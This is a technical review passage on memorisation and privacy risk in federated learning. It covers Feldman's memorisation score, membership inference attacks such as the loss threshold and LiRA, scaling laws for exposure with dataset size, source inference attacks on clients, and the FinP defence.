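Here h is the trained model, and S^{∖i} is the dataset without example i. The probabilities are over the randomness of training. If models trained with a patient's scan diagnose it correctly 95% of the time, and models trained without it do so 30% of the time, the score is 0.65. Feldman suggests counting a label as memorised if its score is above a fixed threshold, such as 0.5.

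The memorisation score, averaged over the examples and over random draws of the dataset, equals the expected generalisation gap in accuracy. A hospital whose model has a gap of 18 percentage points would have an average score of about 0.18. But that average could mean that every record scores 0.18, or that 18% of records score 1 and the rest score 0.

Suppose a hospital trains a model on 2,000 records, one of which belongs to a patient with a very rare condition. The model would diagnose each of the other 1,999 patients equally well if their record were left out of training, but it gets the rare case right only because that record was included. Averaged over all 2,000 records, this corresponds to a gap of 0.05 percentage points between training and test accuracy. No ordinary test set could detect so small a gap, even though the model has completely memorised one patient's label.

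A local model can have low memorisation scores and still have a large generalisation gap. For example, a small clinic's 15 training images might all show the same patient on the same day, and the local model might label all 15 correctly. Removing any one image changes almost nothing, because the other 14 are nearly identical, so every memorisation score is close to zero. The model may still do badly on the clinic's next patients. Average memorisation doesn't equal the generalisation gap here because that equality assumes independent examples, and these 15 images provide little more information than one.

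One would have to remove all 15 images together to find out what the model has retained about this patient. Duplicated text poses the same problem. In one centralised experiment by Bossy and colleagues, a language model with a large LoRA adapter reproduced 0.6% of test passages exactly when the medical records appeared once in the training data, and 50% when they appeared ten times. Removing one of the ten copies would probably have made little difference, so each copy could have had a low memorisation score even though the model could reproduce the text.

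Membership inference is often easier when the gap is large. *CSVAR* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) found that attacks performed close to guessing on moderately trained models and clearly better on heavily over-fitted ones. But a small gap does not protect the patient with the rare condition.

### Why accurate models may need to memorise rare examples

Feldman argues that avoiding memorisation altogether would often make models less accurate. In this argument, each class is a mixture of many subpopulations, such as different species of bird photographed from different angles. A few subpopulations are common, and a long tail of others are rare. A model often can't predict the label of a subpopulation until it has seen at least one example of it.

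In a dataset of n examples, some subpopulations will appear exactly once. Some of these are so rare that they will almost never appear again, so memorising their examples has almost no benefit. Others make up about 1/n of all data, and memorising their single example improves predictions on all future cases of that kind. With only one example from each subpopulation, the algorithm cannot distinguish the rare ones from the more frequent ones, so it must memorise both to predict well on the latter.

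Feldman's theorem puts a price on failing to do so. In a simplified setting with correct labels, where each subpopulation is a single point,

$$\text{error}\;\ge\;\text{lowest possible error}+\tau_1\cdot\mathbb{E}[m_1],\qquad \tau_1=\frac{\mathbb{E}[p^2(1-p)^{n-1}]}{\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)^{n-1}]}.$$

Here m₁ is the number of examples that appear once and that the trained model gets wrong, and p is the frequency of a subpopulation. The factor p(1 − p)^{n−1} is proportional to the chance of seeing that subpopulation exactly once, so τ₁ is the average frequency of a subpopulation that has appeared once. Feldman calculates this for 50,000 examples from 50,000 subpopulations that follow Zipf's law, under which the i-th most common has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples appear only once, and each one that the model fails to fit adds at least 0.47/n to the error. A model that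 fits none of them has an error about 7 percentage points above the best possible error, which is about 15% with ten classes.

The same reasoning helps explain why small datasets encourage memorisation. Suppose a hospital's cases fall into 1,000 types that follow Zipf's law. About 13% of the records in a sample of 2,000 would be the only example of their type, compared with about 70% in a sample of 20. A model trained only on those 20 records would have just one example of most of the types it had seen, so it would have to memorise those examples or get them wrong.

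How much the shared model relies on one record depends on how common that type of case is across all clients. A case that is unique at a small clinic may have hundreds of counterparts at other hospitals, and the shared model can then learn it without the clinic's record. But if a clinic holds the only 20 cases of a disease among 100,000 records, the shared model can diagnose the disease reliably only if it retains something from those 20. That clinic's records are then the most exposed, and it also loses the most if the model does not retain them. Feldman's results therefore imply that limiting memorisation, through regularisation or differential privacy, can reduce accuracy more for uncommon groups than for common ones.

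Feldman describes some direct evidence for the theory from a follow-up study with Chiyuan Zhang, in which removing memorised examples from standard image datasets significantly reduced accuracy. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorised rare examples can also help a model to handle new combinations of rare features. However, the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) notes that it is unclear how far the formal results apply to typical datasets, and that memorisation may harm performance when many labels are wrong. Wrong labels are a particular concern for small clients, which have few other examples that could reveal a mistake.

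### Measurements in federated training

In *Rethinking Federated Unlearning via the Lens of Memorization*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) adapted Feldman's score to whole clients. They trained a shared model with ten clients, retrained it several times without one of them, and compared how well the models classified that client's examples. This avoids the problem of near-identical records, because retraining leaves out all of a client's data at once.

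On CIFAR-100, divided with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5, the retrained models were 65% accurate on the least memorised 80% of the missing client's examples. They were 64% accurate on ordinary test images, so the other clients had supplied most of what the model needed to classify these examples. On the most memorised 5%, accuracy was only 22%. Some of this gap results from how memorisation is scored, since an example can score highly only if the retrained models tend to get it wrong. Still, the shared model depended on this client mainly for a minority of its examples.

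Studies of language models usually measure memorisation by testing whether a model reproduces training text. Bossy and colleagues fine-tuned models across three clients for five rounds, with one pass over the data per round, and found that memorisation of medical records increased every round. Before fine-tuning, the models reproduced fewer than 0.06% of the test passages, so any further memorisation evidently came from fine-tuning. In a centralised run, memorisation kept rising after accuracy stopped improving. Federated training mostly led to less memorisation than centralised training, though Llama 2 7B was an exception.

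Udsa, Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Cross-Client Memorization of Training Data in Large Language Models*, found that federated training did not consistently reduce memorisation. They prompted a model with the beginnings of training texts and used a plagiarism detector to compare its output with the clients' data. Federated training gave a lower memorisation rate than centralised training for summarisation (0.43% against 0.56%) but a higher one for dialogue (3.99% against 3.42%) and question answering (2.92% against 2.15%). They also found no clear trend in memorisation with the number of rounds.

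Bossy and colleagues looked for exact or near-exact copies of medical records that they had inserted into other training data, while Udsa and colleagues also counted paraphrases and similar ideas in the ordinary training text. In the dialogue task, prompts from one client produced text resembling another client's data almost as often as text resembling its own (1.45% against 1.53%). Some of those matches may be common phrases that the model would have produced anyway.

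Guo and colleagues found that memorisation does not require repeated passes over the data. They gave an 8-billion-parameter model the first 80% of a training email and compared its continuation with the original. The share of nearly perfect continuations rose from 0.4% in the first ten rounds to about 1.5% in the last ten, although clients used each record only once. Some of these continuations may have been easy to predict, because emails contain signatures and quoted replies.

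None of these language-model experiments tests whether data from small clients is memorised more. Udsa and colleagues sampled 4,000 texts from each client, so even the smallest client had a large dataset by the standards of this problem. Bossy and colleagues distributed the medical records in proportion to the size of each client's dataset and report memorisation for all the records together.

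## Membership inference and the size of the training set

In a membership inference attack, someone who already has a record tries to work out whether a model was trained on it. The answer can itself be sensitive. *Membership Inference Attacks on Deep Regression Models for Neuroimaging* (Gupta, Stripelis and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a model trained on brain scans from a study of depression. Anyone who has a person's scan and finds it was in the training data learns something about that person's mental health. Researchers can repeat these attacks on models trained with more or fewer records, which tests the effect of dataset size more directly than the language-model experiments did.

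### The loss-threshold attack and the generalisation gap

A model usually has a lower loss on its training records than on new ones. In *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017) worked out how much an attacker can learn from this difference. In their test, a coin flip decides whether the attacker receives a random training record (a member) or a new record from the same distribution (a non-member), and the attacker guesses which it is. The attacker's advantage is the share of members it correctly identifies (the true positive rate, or TPR) minus the share of non-members it mistakes for members (the false positive rate, or FPR). The advantage is 0 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect attack. An advantage of 0.2 means 60% accuracy in this test.

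Suppose the loss always lies between 0 and B. The attacker queries the model, calculates the loss ℓ on the record, and answers "non-member" with probability ℓ/B. If the average loss is L_train on training records and L_test on new ones, the attack calls a member a member with probability 1 − L_train/B, and a non-member with probability 1 − L_test/B. Subtracting gives

$$\text{advantage}=\Bigl(1-\frac{L_{\text{train}}}{B}\Bigr)-\Bigl(1-\frac{L_{\text{test}}}{B}\Bigr)=\frac{L_{\text{test}}-L_{\text{train}}}{B}.$$

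The advantage is therefore the generalisation gap divided by B. If the loss is 0 for correct classifications and 1 for wrong ones, then B = 1, and the attacker answers "member" whenever the model is right. The advantage then equals the accuracy gap, which on average also equals Feldman's memorisation score. If a hospital's model correctly classifies 99% of training images and 81% of new ones, the advantage is 0.18. The number of images doesn't appear in the formula, so a small client is more exposed to this attack only if its gap is larger.

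Neural networks normally train with a loss that has no upper limit, so the attacker uses a threshold and answers "member" if the record's loss is below the average training loss. Developers often publish this average. Yeom and colleagues tried the attack on convolutional networks, each trained on 7,500 images from CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. It identified more than 99% of the members. Of the images it called members, 69% were members for CIFAR-10 and 87% for CIFAR-100. For handwritten digits, which networks classify well even when the images are new, only 50.5% were members, hardly better than guessing.

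### Leakage without over-fitting

Over-fitting is enough for this attack to work, but Yeom and colleagues also prove that membership can leak without it. In their example, a sabotaged training program uses a secret key to generate a random-looking input and a random label from each training record, then trains the model to give that label for that input. Someone with the key can regenerate the input from any record and check whether the model gives the expected label. With ten classes and three keys, a non-member passes all three checks by chance about once in a thousand times. The model behaves almost normally on ordinary inputs, so its generalisation gap hardly changes. Convolutional networks trained this way lost very little accuracy. A client that runs someone else's training software therefore can't rule out leakage by measuring its own generalisation gap.

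Honest training can produce a milder version of the same problem. The hospital model in the earlier example had almost no generalisation gap, but had completely memorised the label of one patient with a very rare condition. An attacker who knows how models usually handle such a case could recognise the memorisation.

### The likelihood-ratio attack and low false positive rates

A loss threshold treats all records alike, although an ordinary X-ray of healthy lungs may have a low loss whether or not the model trained on it. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, developed the likelihood-ratio attack, or LiRA, which judges each record by its own standard. It works as follows:

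1. The attacker trains many shadow models, which imitate the target model on similar data. Some have the record in their training set and others do not.
2. For each shadow model, the attacker takes the probability p that it gives to the record's correct label and calculates log(p/(1 − p)). This makes the values roughly follow a normal distribution.
3. The attacker fits one normal distribution to the values from models that trained on the record and another to the values from models that did not.
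4. The attacker calculates the same value t for the target model and compares how likely it is under each distribution:

$$\Lambda=\frac{\mathcal{N}(t;\mu_{\text{in}},\sigma_{\text{in}}^2)}{\mathcal{N}(t;\mu_{\text{out}},\sigma_{\text{out}}^2)}.$$

The attacker classifies an example as a member if Λ is above a threshold, and raising the threshold lowers the FPR. Other clients in a federation are well placed to run this attack because they have similar data for training shadow models.

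Carlini and colleagues also argue that researchers should report the TPR at a very low FPR, such as 0.1%, and not the average accuracy. Suppose an attacker has the records of 20,000 people, and a hospital trained on 200 of them. Consider two attacks with almost the same advantage:

| Attack | TPR | FPR | Advantage | Members flagged | Non-members flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Member" whenever the model is right | 99% | 81% | 0.18 | 198 | 16,038 |
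| A more selective attack | 20% | 0.1% | 0.199 | 40 | about 20 |

Only 1.2% of the people the first attack flagged were in the training data, compared with 1% of everyone on the list. The selective attack does far more damage because two-thirds of the people it flags were in the training data.

A membership inference attack can perform better than chance overall but identify no members at a low false-positive rate (FPR). Carlini and colleagues tested the loss-threshold attack on a CIFAR-10 network that was trained on 25,000 images and was 92% accurate on new ones. The attack was 60% accurate on an even mix of members and non-members, largely because it recognised non-members by their high losses. At an FPR of 0.1%, it identified no members. Only 48% of the images in the lowest 1% by loss were members. At low FPRs, the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA) identified about ten times as many members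 as earlier attacks.

Membership inference is still linked to over-fitting under this stricter measure. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found a strong relationship between LiRA's success and the ratio of test loss to training loss, and proposed using the ratio to monitor risk with little computation and without running an attack. Very small clients would struggle to use it because they can hold out too few records for testing.

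### How exposure falls with examples per class

Tobaben, Ito and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Dataset Properties on Membership Inference Vulnerability of Deep Transfer Learning*, studied how quickly LiRA's advantage falls as the training set grows. They begin with a classifier simple enough to analyse exactly. The true class means m_c are orthogonal unit vectors, and the examples of each class c are normally distributed around m_c with covariance Σ. In training, the classifier averages S examples from each class. It then scores a new example x by its inner product with each average and chooses the class with the highest score. The attacker sees the scores and tries to tell whether x was one of the training examples.

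If x was in the training set, it makes up 1/S of the average for its class. This shifts its own score by about ⟨x, x − m⟩/S, where m is the true mean of its class. But the score also varies with the choice of the other training examples, and the standard deviation of that variation is about √(xᵀΣx/S). The attacker therefore has to detect a shift that shrinks as 1/S against noise that shrinks only as 1/√S. The ratio of the two falls as 1/√S, and for large S the advantage at a fixed FPR is

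$$\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}\;\approx\;\frac{1}{\sqrt{S}}\cdot\frac{|\langle x,\,x-m\rangle|}{\sqrt{x^{\top}\Sigma x}}\cdot\frac{e^{-z^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}.$$

Here z is the point of the standard normal distribution that corresponds to the chosen FPR. The middle factor tends to be larger for records far from the mean of their class, so unusual records are more exposed.

Going from 10 to 1,000 examples per class multiplies √S by ten, so the advantage falls to a tenth. An attacker who identified 30% of members at an FPR of 0.1% would then identify about 3%. The formula is less accurate when S is small, particularly if the TPR is close to 100%, because the advantage cannot exceed 1.

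Tobaben and colleagues tested whether real networks follow the same law. They took a vision transformer pretrained on a large public image collection and trained a new last layer on each of several smaller datasets, including CIFAR-10, satellite photographs and microscope images of tissue. They then attacked the trained models with LiRA, using 256 shadow models. On a logarithmic scale, the advantage fell roughly in a straight line as the number of examples per class rose. A regression on the numbers of examples and classes explained 93% of the variation at an FPR of 0.001. At higher FPRs the slope was about −0.5, as the theory predicts. More classes increased exposure, although less regularly, which the simplified model does not predict.

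Results from *Empirical Comparison of Membership Inference Attacks in Deep Transfer Learning* (2025) also fit the square-root law fairly well, even for very small datasets. In one set of tests, LiRA's TPR at an FPR of 0.001 was 84% with 8 examples per class, 54% with 16 and 39% with 32. The law predicts that the advantage should halve between 8 and 32, to about 42%. The TPR of ML-Leaks, an older attack that used only one shadow model, fell much more steeply. At an FPR of 0.01, it dropped from 37% to 3% over the same range, while LiRA's dropped from 97% to 57%. Researchers who used only ML-Leaks would have concluded that 32 examples per class give almost complete protection.

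### The most exposed records and other limits

Individual records can differ widely from the average. Tobaben and colleagues measured the TPR separately for each record in the tissue images. For the three quantiles they examined, the advantage fell with slopes between −0.48 and −0.57, but for the most exposed record the slope was only −0.27. A hundred times more data therefore reduces that record's exposure by a factor of about 3.5, compared with ten for a slope of −0.5. Reducing it tenfold would take about 5,000 times more data.

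They also asked how much data would bring the TPR down to the limit set by differential privacy, a formal guarantee with a parameter epsilon, where smaller means stricter. At epsilon 1, the guarantee allows a TPR of at most about 0.27% at an FPR of 0.1%. Extrapolating from their measurements, they estimated the number of examples per class that a problem with two classes would need:

| Epsilon | Average record, FPR 0.1 | Average record, FPR 0.01 | Average record, FPR 0.001 | Most exposed record, FPR 0.1 |
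|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 5,400 | 69,000 | 320,000 | 5.5 billion |
| 0.50 | 1,100 | 16,000 | 88,000 | 260 million |
| 0.75 | 360 | 5,900 | 38,000 | 35 million |
| 1.00 | 160 | 2,700 | 19,000 | 7 million |

At an FPR of 0.1, 160 examples per class would be enough for the average record, while the most exposed record would need 7 million. Even with this many examples, there would be no guarantee, because a stronger attack could do better than LiRA. The tenfold reduction for a hundredfold increase in data is only approximate, because the columns imply a somewhat steeper slope of about −0.63 at an FPR of 0.001.

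The regression transferred well to another pretrained network and to a method that fine-tunes small extra parameters throughout the network. But it underestimated the exposure of networks trained from scratch, which Tobaben and colleagues checked using results from Carlini and colleagues. One possible reason is that all the parameters of such a network are learned from the sensitive data. Another is that Carlini and colleagues used a stronger version of the attack, which queries several altered copies of each image. Tobaben and colleagues add that the law may not hold for large networks trained from scratch, or against an attacker who already knows most of the other training records.

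### From examples per class to clients

None of these experiments was federated, so applying the law to a federated client is an inference. The inference is most plausible for personal fine-tuning, where a client trains a new last layer on a finished shared model and lets others query the result. A client with 20 images in ten classes has two images per class (S = 2), far below the range in which the average record is reasonably safe.

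The law depends on the number of examples per class, S, not the total, so label skew can either raise or lower vulnerability. A client with 100 images of one class has S = 100, while a client with 100 images spread evenly over ten classes has S = 10. At the hospital with 200 chest X-rays, about 196 show healthy lungs and four show pneumonia. If the law held separately for each class, the patients with pneumonia would be about seven times as exposed as the others. Tobaben and colleagues did not test this, because they gave every class the same number of examples.

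A record's exposure through the shared model also depends on how the server combines the clients' models. The class-mean classifier illustrates this when one client has 60 examples of a class and another has 600. If the server weights the clients by size, it gets the mean of all 660 examples, and every record is equally influential. In the units of the formula, each record's exposure is then proportional to 1/√660, or 0.039. If the server weights the clients equally, the exposure is 0.123 for a record at the small client and 0.012 for one at the large client. If an attacker saw the small client's own average before the server combined it, the exposure of a record there would be 1/√60, or 0.129. In this simple case, equal weighting gives the small client almost no protection, while weighting by size reduces its exposure by about two-thirds.

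### Brain scans from eight learners

In an early federated test, Gupta and colleagues used 10,446 brain scans from healthy volunteers in UK Biobank, a large medical database, to train and test networks that predict a person's age. Eight clients held 8,356 training scans between them, and the other 2,090 scans were the test data. The main network, a 3D convolutional network, trained for 25 rounds of four local epochs each, so it used each training scan 100 times.

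Each learner then attacked the other seven. It trained a classifier to distinguish its own training scans from scans that the network had not seen, using the shared models from the last five rounds. The classifier's inputs included the network's predictions, the true ages and the gradients, which tend to be smaller for records the network has fitted. The learner then applied the classifier to another learner's scans. With eight learners there are 56 ordered pairs of attacker and victim, and Gupta and colleagues counted an attack as successful if its accuracy was above 50%. They compared three ways of dividing the scans, where "IID" means that the learners' volunteers had similar ages:

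| Division of scans | Average accuracy of successful attacks | Successful pairs out of 56 | Error on training scans | Error on test scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sizes, IID | 60.06% | 56 | 2.16 years | 3.01 years |
| Equal sizes, non-IID | 61.00% | 28 | 3.41 years | 3.81 years |
| Skewed sizes, non-IID | 64.12% | 25 | 2.83 years | 3.47 years |

Across all 56 pairs, attack accuracy averages about 49% in the skewed case, no better than chance, compared with 60% in the equal IID case. The averages for successful attacks alone suggest that membership leaks more when learners have unequal amounts of data, but the number of successful pairs fell from 56 to 25. A second network, which processes the scans slice by slice, gives the same pattern, with 24 successful pairs and an overall average of 49% in the skewed case.

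The individual results range from 27% to 83%, and many attacks were systematically worse than chance. Age may explain this. In the non-IID cases, an attacker's own scans come mostly from one age range, while the unseen scans probably cover all ages. A classifier trained on both sets can learn to label people of the attacker's typical age as members. It will then seem to succeed against learners with volunteers of similar ages and do worse than chance against the rest, even if the network has memorised nothing. Consistent with this, Gupta and colleagues found that attacks worked better between learners with similar distributions. Some of the highest accuracies may therefore reflect similarity in age rather than membership.

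The experiment also had no condition with skewed sizes and IID ages, so it can't isolate the effect of size. The fairest comparison available is between the two non-IID cases, where the number of successful pairs hardly changed.

The gap between training and test error was larger in the equal IID case (0.85 years) than in the skewed case (0.64 years). Yeom and colleagues have a formula for models with normally distributed errors, in which the attacker's advantage depends only on the ratio of typical test error to typical training error. Applied to the errors in this study, it gives an expected attack accuracy of 58% for equal IID, 53% for equal non-IID and 55% for skewed non-IID. By this measure, the shared model leaked most when the learners were alike. The formula is only a rough guide, however. For the same type of network trained centrally, it gives 69%, whereas Gupta and colleagues measured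 60% for an attack that used only the error and 76% for one that used the prediction and the true age separately.

These results are still good evidence that federated training does not prevent membership inference, since all 56 attacks did better than chance in the equal IID case, but they are only weak evidence that unequal client sizes make the problem worse.

### Tests that vary the amount of data

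In *Privacy and Accuracy Implications of Model Complexity and Integration*, Németh, Lozano and colleagues (2023) gave ten clients the same mix of classes but different amounts of data, typically from 1,000 to 10,000 images. To do this, they drew one list of client shares from a Dirichlet distribution with α = 0.85 and applied it to every class of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Every client trained for one epoch in each of 150 rounds. The researchers then ran the loss-threshold attack on the last model each client sent to the server.

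Smaller clients leaked more. The table shows the correlation between the logarithm of a client's dataset size and the attacker's advantage, for networks with different numbers of parameters:

| Parameters | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | −0.62 | −0.54 |
| 100,000 | −0.65 | −0.70 |
| 400,000 | −0.57 | −0.85 |
| 1.6 million | −0.87 | −0.90 |

This is the most direct evidence so far for the first three links of the chain, because label skew cannot have caused the small clients' greater exposure. The difference appeared even though every client trained for the same number of epochs, a schedule under which the stability bound of Hardt and colleagues does not predict one.

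The evidence does not extend to very small clients. Németh and colleagues left out clients with fewer than 400 images, three of the 50 in their CIFAR experiments, because the results for them varied too much. Their attacker sets the threshold using 1% of a client's records, which is fewer than four records for a client that small. The correlations also describe average advantage. When the researchers compared the loss-threshold attack, LiRA and a third attack on CIFAR-10, all three gave similar results for which models were most exposed overall, with correlations of at least 0.83. But at a fixed FPR, LiRA's results were almost unrelated to those of the other two. The clients that are easiest to attack on average may therefore not be those where an attacker can identify a few records with confidence.

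Larger networks leaked more too, and they were more accurate. This suggests giving small clients smaller networks, which some federations do anyway because their devices differ in computing power. Each such client trains only part of the server's network. Németh and colleagues compared nine ways of choosing that part. The server's network had 100,000 parameters, and eight of the ten clients trained networks of 30,000. When a client received a new random part in every round, its model leaked less but was much less accurate. On CIFAR-10, the clients' average accuracy ranged from 32% to 70% across the nine methods, while a summary score for the attacks, on which 50% is chance, ranged only from 50.8% to 52.3%.

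In *Mitigating Membership Inference Vulnerability in Personalized Federated Learning*, Jung, Biswas and Palamidessi (2025) examined groups of clients instead of single ones. In the method they studied, the server keeps several models and each client joins the one that best fits its data, so a minority with unusual data gets its own model. They divided 200 clients with handwritten digits into a majority and a minority. When the minority made up 10% of clients, attacks on its model were 81% accurate, compared with 51.5% for the majority. Attack accuracy fell to 63% when the minority made up 30% of clients, and was 52% when the two groups were equal in size.

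In terms of advantage, these figures for the minority are 0.62, 0.26 and 0.04. Under the square-root law, five times as many clients should have reduced the advantage only to about 0.28. One explanation is that Jung and colleagues used an older type of shadow-model attack that, like ML-Leaks, may fail on larger datasets that LiRA could still attack. Their finding that risk hardly changes above a certain size may therefore be due more to the attack than to the data. The result for the small minority is harder to dismiss, because even this attack succeeded. It also shows that a client with a reasonable amount of data can be exposed if few others train the same model.

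### Attacks that use many rounds

All these tests examine models from the end of training, but the server and the other clients see many earlier versions. The survey by Bai and colleagues distinguishes attacks on the content of updates from attacks on trends, which follow how the model's output on a record changes from round to round. A record's loss may fall faster when its owner takes part, even if the final loss looks unremarkable. Bai, Liu and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *United We Defend* that reducing over-fitting only in the final model is not enough. In their experiments, the gap in average loss between members and non-members widened considerably after about 60 rounds, with or without a defence. Gupta and colleagues likewise found that attacks on their shared models became more successful as training went on.

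*United We Defend* also separates non-members into records that no client trained on and records that belong to other clients. Without defences, the shared model treats other clients' records much like the target client's own, especially when the clients' data are similar, because it has trained on both. An attack may then show that some client in the federation holds a record without achieving the aim of source inference, which is to identify that client. But if only some clients use a defence, their training differs from that of the others, which makes their records easier to tell from those of undefended clients. A small client that protects itself alone may therefore make its records harder to distinguish from data outside the federation but easier to distinguish from other clients' data.

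## Source inference and unequal risk among clients

*Source Inference Attacks in Federated Learning* (Hu, Salcic and colleagues, 2021) introduced source inference, which traces a known training record to the client that supplied it. The paper gives the example of hospitals that jointly train a model to diagnose COVID-19. An attacker who knows only that a patient's record was used in training can tell that the patient had a test. If the attacker also learns which hospital supplied the record, and that hospital is in a high-risk area, the patient may face discrimination.

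### How the server identifies the source

The attacker is the server. It follows the training protocol and does extra calculations on the models it receives, so clients can't notice the attack. It already has a record and knows that some client trained on it. It runs the record through each client's local model and picks the client whose model has the lowest loss. If three hospitals' models have losses of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8 on a scan, it picks the second hospital. Secure aggregation would block this attack.

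Hu and colleagues derive the rule from Bayes' theorem. They assume that training is partly random, and that the probability of ending up with a given model falls exponentially with its total loss on the training records, at a rate set by a number γ. The probability that client k, with model θ_k, is the source of record z is then

$$P(k\mid\theta_k,z)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sigma\!\left(\frac{\ell_{\text{without}}(z)-\ell(\theta_k,z)}{\gamma}+\log\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}\right)\right],\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

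Here λ is the probability, before the server looks at the model, that client k owns the record z. It is 1/K if all K clients are equally likely to own it. The loss of client k's model on the record is ℓ(θ_k, z), and ℓ_without(z) is the typical loss of models trained without it. The expectation averages over what the server doesn't know about the other records and their owners.

With ten clients, λ is 10%. If client k's model does no better on the record than models that never saw it, the fraction is zero and the probability stays at 10%. A fraction of 2.2 raises the probability to 50%, and 4.4 raises it to 90%. The attack therefore fails when all the local models have the same loss on the record, because the losses then don't indicate which client the record came from.

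The proof also assumes that a record's content doesn't indicate which client owns it. In the formula, ℓ_without refers to models trained on client k's other records, so the difference in losses measures memorisation, much like Feldman's score. The server doesn't have such models, so it compares client k's model with those of the other clients. This is a reasonable substitute if the clients have similar data. But if one client holds nearly all the ship images, its model will have the lowest loss even on ship images it wasn't trained on, so the attack can succeed without memorisation.

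### Memorised records and uneven class mixes

Hu and colleagues tested the attack on six datasets: synthetic data, location visits, shopping purchases, tissue images, handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. They used 100 training records from each client and reported the attack's highest success rate over 20 rounds. Lowering the Dirichlet parameter α from 10 to 0.1 raised the success rate on all six datasets. Raising the number of local epochs from 2 to 6 increased it on the tissue images, CIFAR-10 and the location data, but hardly changed it on the other three, where the extra epochs did not increase over-fitting much either.

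In an extension of this work, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Source Inference Attacks*, varied α and the number of epochs together, with ten clients. Their results make it possible to estimate how much of the attack's success comes from label skew. Consider an attacker who ignores the models and knows only the clients' class mixes. For each record, this attacker names the client with the largest share of that class. If the ten clients draw their mixes of ten classes independently, and each supplies the same number of test records, the attacker would be right about 11% of the time at α = 100, 27% at α = 1 and 54% at α = 0.1. The table compares these calculated rates with the measured success of source inference:

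| α | Class mixes alone | Digits, 1 epoch | Digits, 10 epochs | CIFAR-10, 1 epoch | CIFAR-10, 10 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11% | 12.1% | 13.5% | 16.6% | 51.1% |
| 1 | 27% | 23.7% | 22.1% | 26.3% | 55.8% |
| 0.1 | 54% | 58.4% | 42.3% | 56.8% | 62.5% |

On handwritten digits, the attack does about as well as the class mixes alone would predict. The same is true for CIFAR-10 with one local epoch, apart from a small excess at α = 100. With ten epochs and α = 100, however, the attack succeeds 51.1% of the time on CIFAR-10, even though the clients have almost the same mix of classes and, under any of the usual ways of splitting the data, almost the same number of records. Label skew can't explain this, so the local models must have retained something about their own records. This is good evidence that longer local training causes leakage, but it doesn't show that small clients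 leak more.

More epochs made the attack less successful on digits when α was low. Hu and colleagues suspect the longer training also helped each local model classify other clients' digits, which made the models' losses more alike.

They conclude that the attack works mainly because of over-fitting, and that over-fitting results mainly from differences between clients' data. But they measure over-fitting as the difference between a local model's accuracy on its own training data and its accuracy on a test set covering the whole federation. A model trained only on deer images could recognise new deer perfectly and still seem severely over-fitted, because the test set also includes trucks and other classes missing from its training data. Their measure therefore rises with label skew almost by definition.

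The attack also works when clients send gradients or predictions instead of whole models. If they send gradients, the server can apply each client's gradient to the shared model and compare the results. This identified the source of 58.3% of CIFAR-10 records at α = 0.1, but only 17.6% at α = 100. If clients send only their predictions on a public dataset, the server can use them to train an imitation of each local model. With private data from CIFAR-100, this identified the source of 18% to 46% of records, depending on α and the number of epochs.

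All these experiments had few clients. Hu and colleagues expect the attack to succeed much less often with thousands of phones, but still more often than guessing would if the local models differ.

### The test of differential privacy

Hu and colleagues (2021) also tried differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit the influence of any one record. With five clients and α = 10, the attack's success on CIFAR-10 fell from 55.2% to 24.4%, close to the 20% expected from guessing. But the model's test accuracy fell from 68.3% to 10.0%, which is chance for ten classes. On the location data, with two clients, attack success fell from 75.1% to 55.1% and test accuracy from 71.2% to 12.3%.

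These results show that enough noise makes both the attack and the model fail, but they provide little evidence about smaller amounts of noise. In the 2023 experiments, Hu and colleagues adjusted the noise until the attack did only slightly better than guessing. On CIFAR-10 with ten clients, the attack still identified 19.5% of sources, about twice the chance rate, although the shared model was 9.9% accurate. Label skew may explain this too, because a model that can't tell classes apart can still favour the classes that are most common at its client.

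### Measuring unequal risk with FinP

An average success rate can hide large differences between clients. Zhao, Srewa and Elmalaki (2025) treat these differences as a question of fairness in *FinP*. They calculate the share of each client's test records that the server attributes correctly, then measure how much this share varies between clients. Their measures include the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the clients' rates divided by their mean, and the gap between the highest and lowest rates. If the server correctly attributes 10% of one client's records and 50% of another's, the coefficient of variation is 0.67 (a standard deviation of 20 points divided by a mean of 30%) and the gap is 40 points.

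The two measures can lead to different conclusions. If a defence halves both rates, to 5% and 25%, the gap falls to 20 points but the coefficient stays at 0.67.

To test whether over-fitting causes the risk, Zhao and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with different numbers of local epochs. With ten epochs per round instead of one, mean attack success rose from 24.31% to 42.9%, and the figure they report for the worst client rose from 27.20% to 51.4%. That label can't be right for all their results, because in an experiment on activity data the "worst client" has a rate of 22.4% but the gap between clients is 48 points, so at least one client must have a rate of 48% or more. The "worst client" figure may be the highest average in any round. The rise in the mean still agrees with the results of Hu and colleagues at α = 100.

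### How FinP tries to even out the risk

FinP uses the curvature of the loss as a sign of over-fitting. When the curvature around a trained model's parameters is high, small changes to them make the model much worse, and such models often generalise badly. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, describes this curvature. Each client estimates the Hessian's largest eigenvalue, which is the curvature in the direction where it is greatest, and its trace, which adds up the curvature in all directions. The client sends both numbers to the server with its model.

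For each client k, the server calculates the average absolute difference between its eigenvalue and those of the other clients, Δ_k, and the same for the trace, H_k. It combines them into a score between 0 and 1:

$$\rho_k=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\Delta_k}{\max_j\Delta_j}+\frac{H_k}{\max_j H_j}\right).$$

In the next round, the client adds a penalty to its usual loss, F_k:

$$F_k^{*}=F_k+\beta\,\rho_k\,\lVert J_k\rVert.$$

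The Jacobian J_k measures how strongly the model's outputs respond to small changes in its inputs, and β sets the strength of the penalty. A client with a high score therefore has to learn a smoother function, which makes individual records harder to fit. The server also gives client k a weight proportional to 1 − ρ_k when it averages the models.

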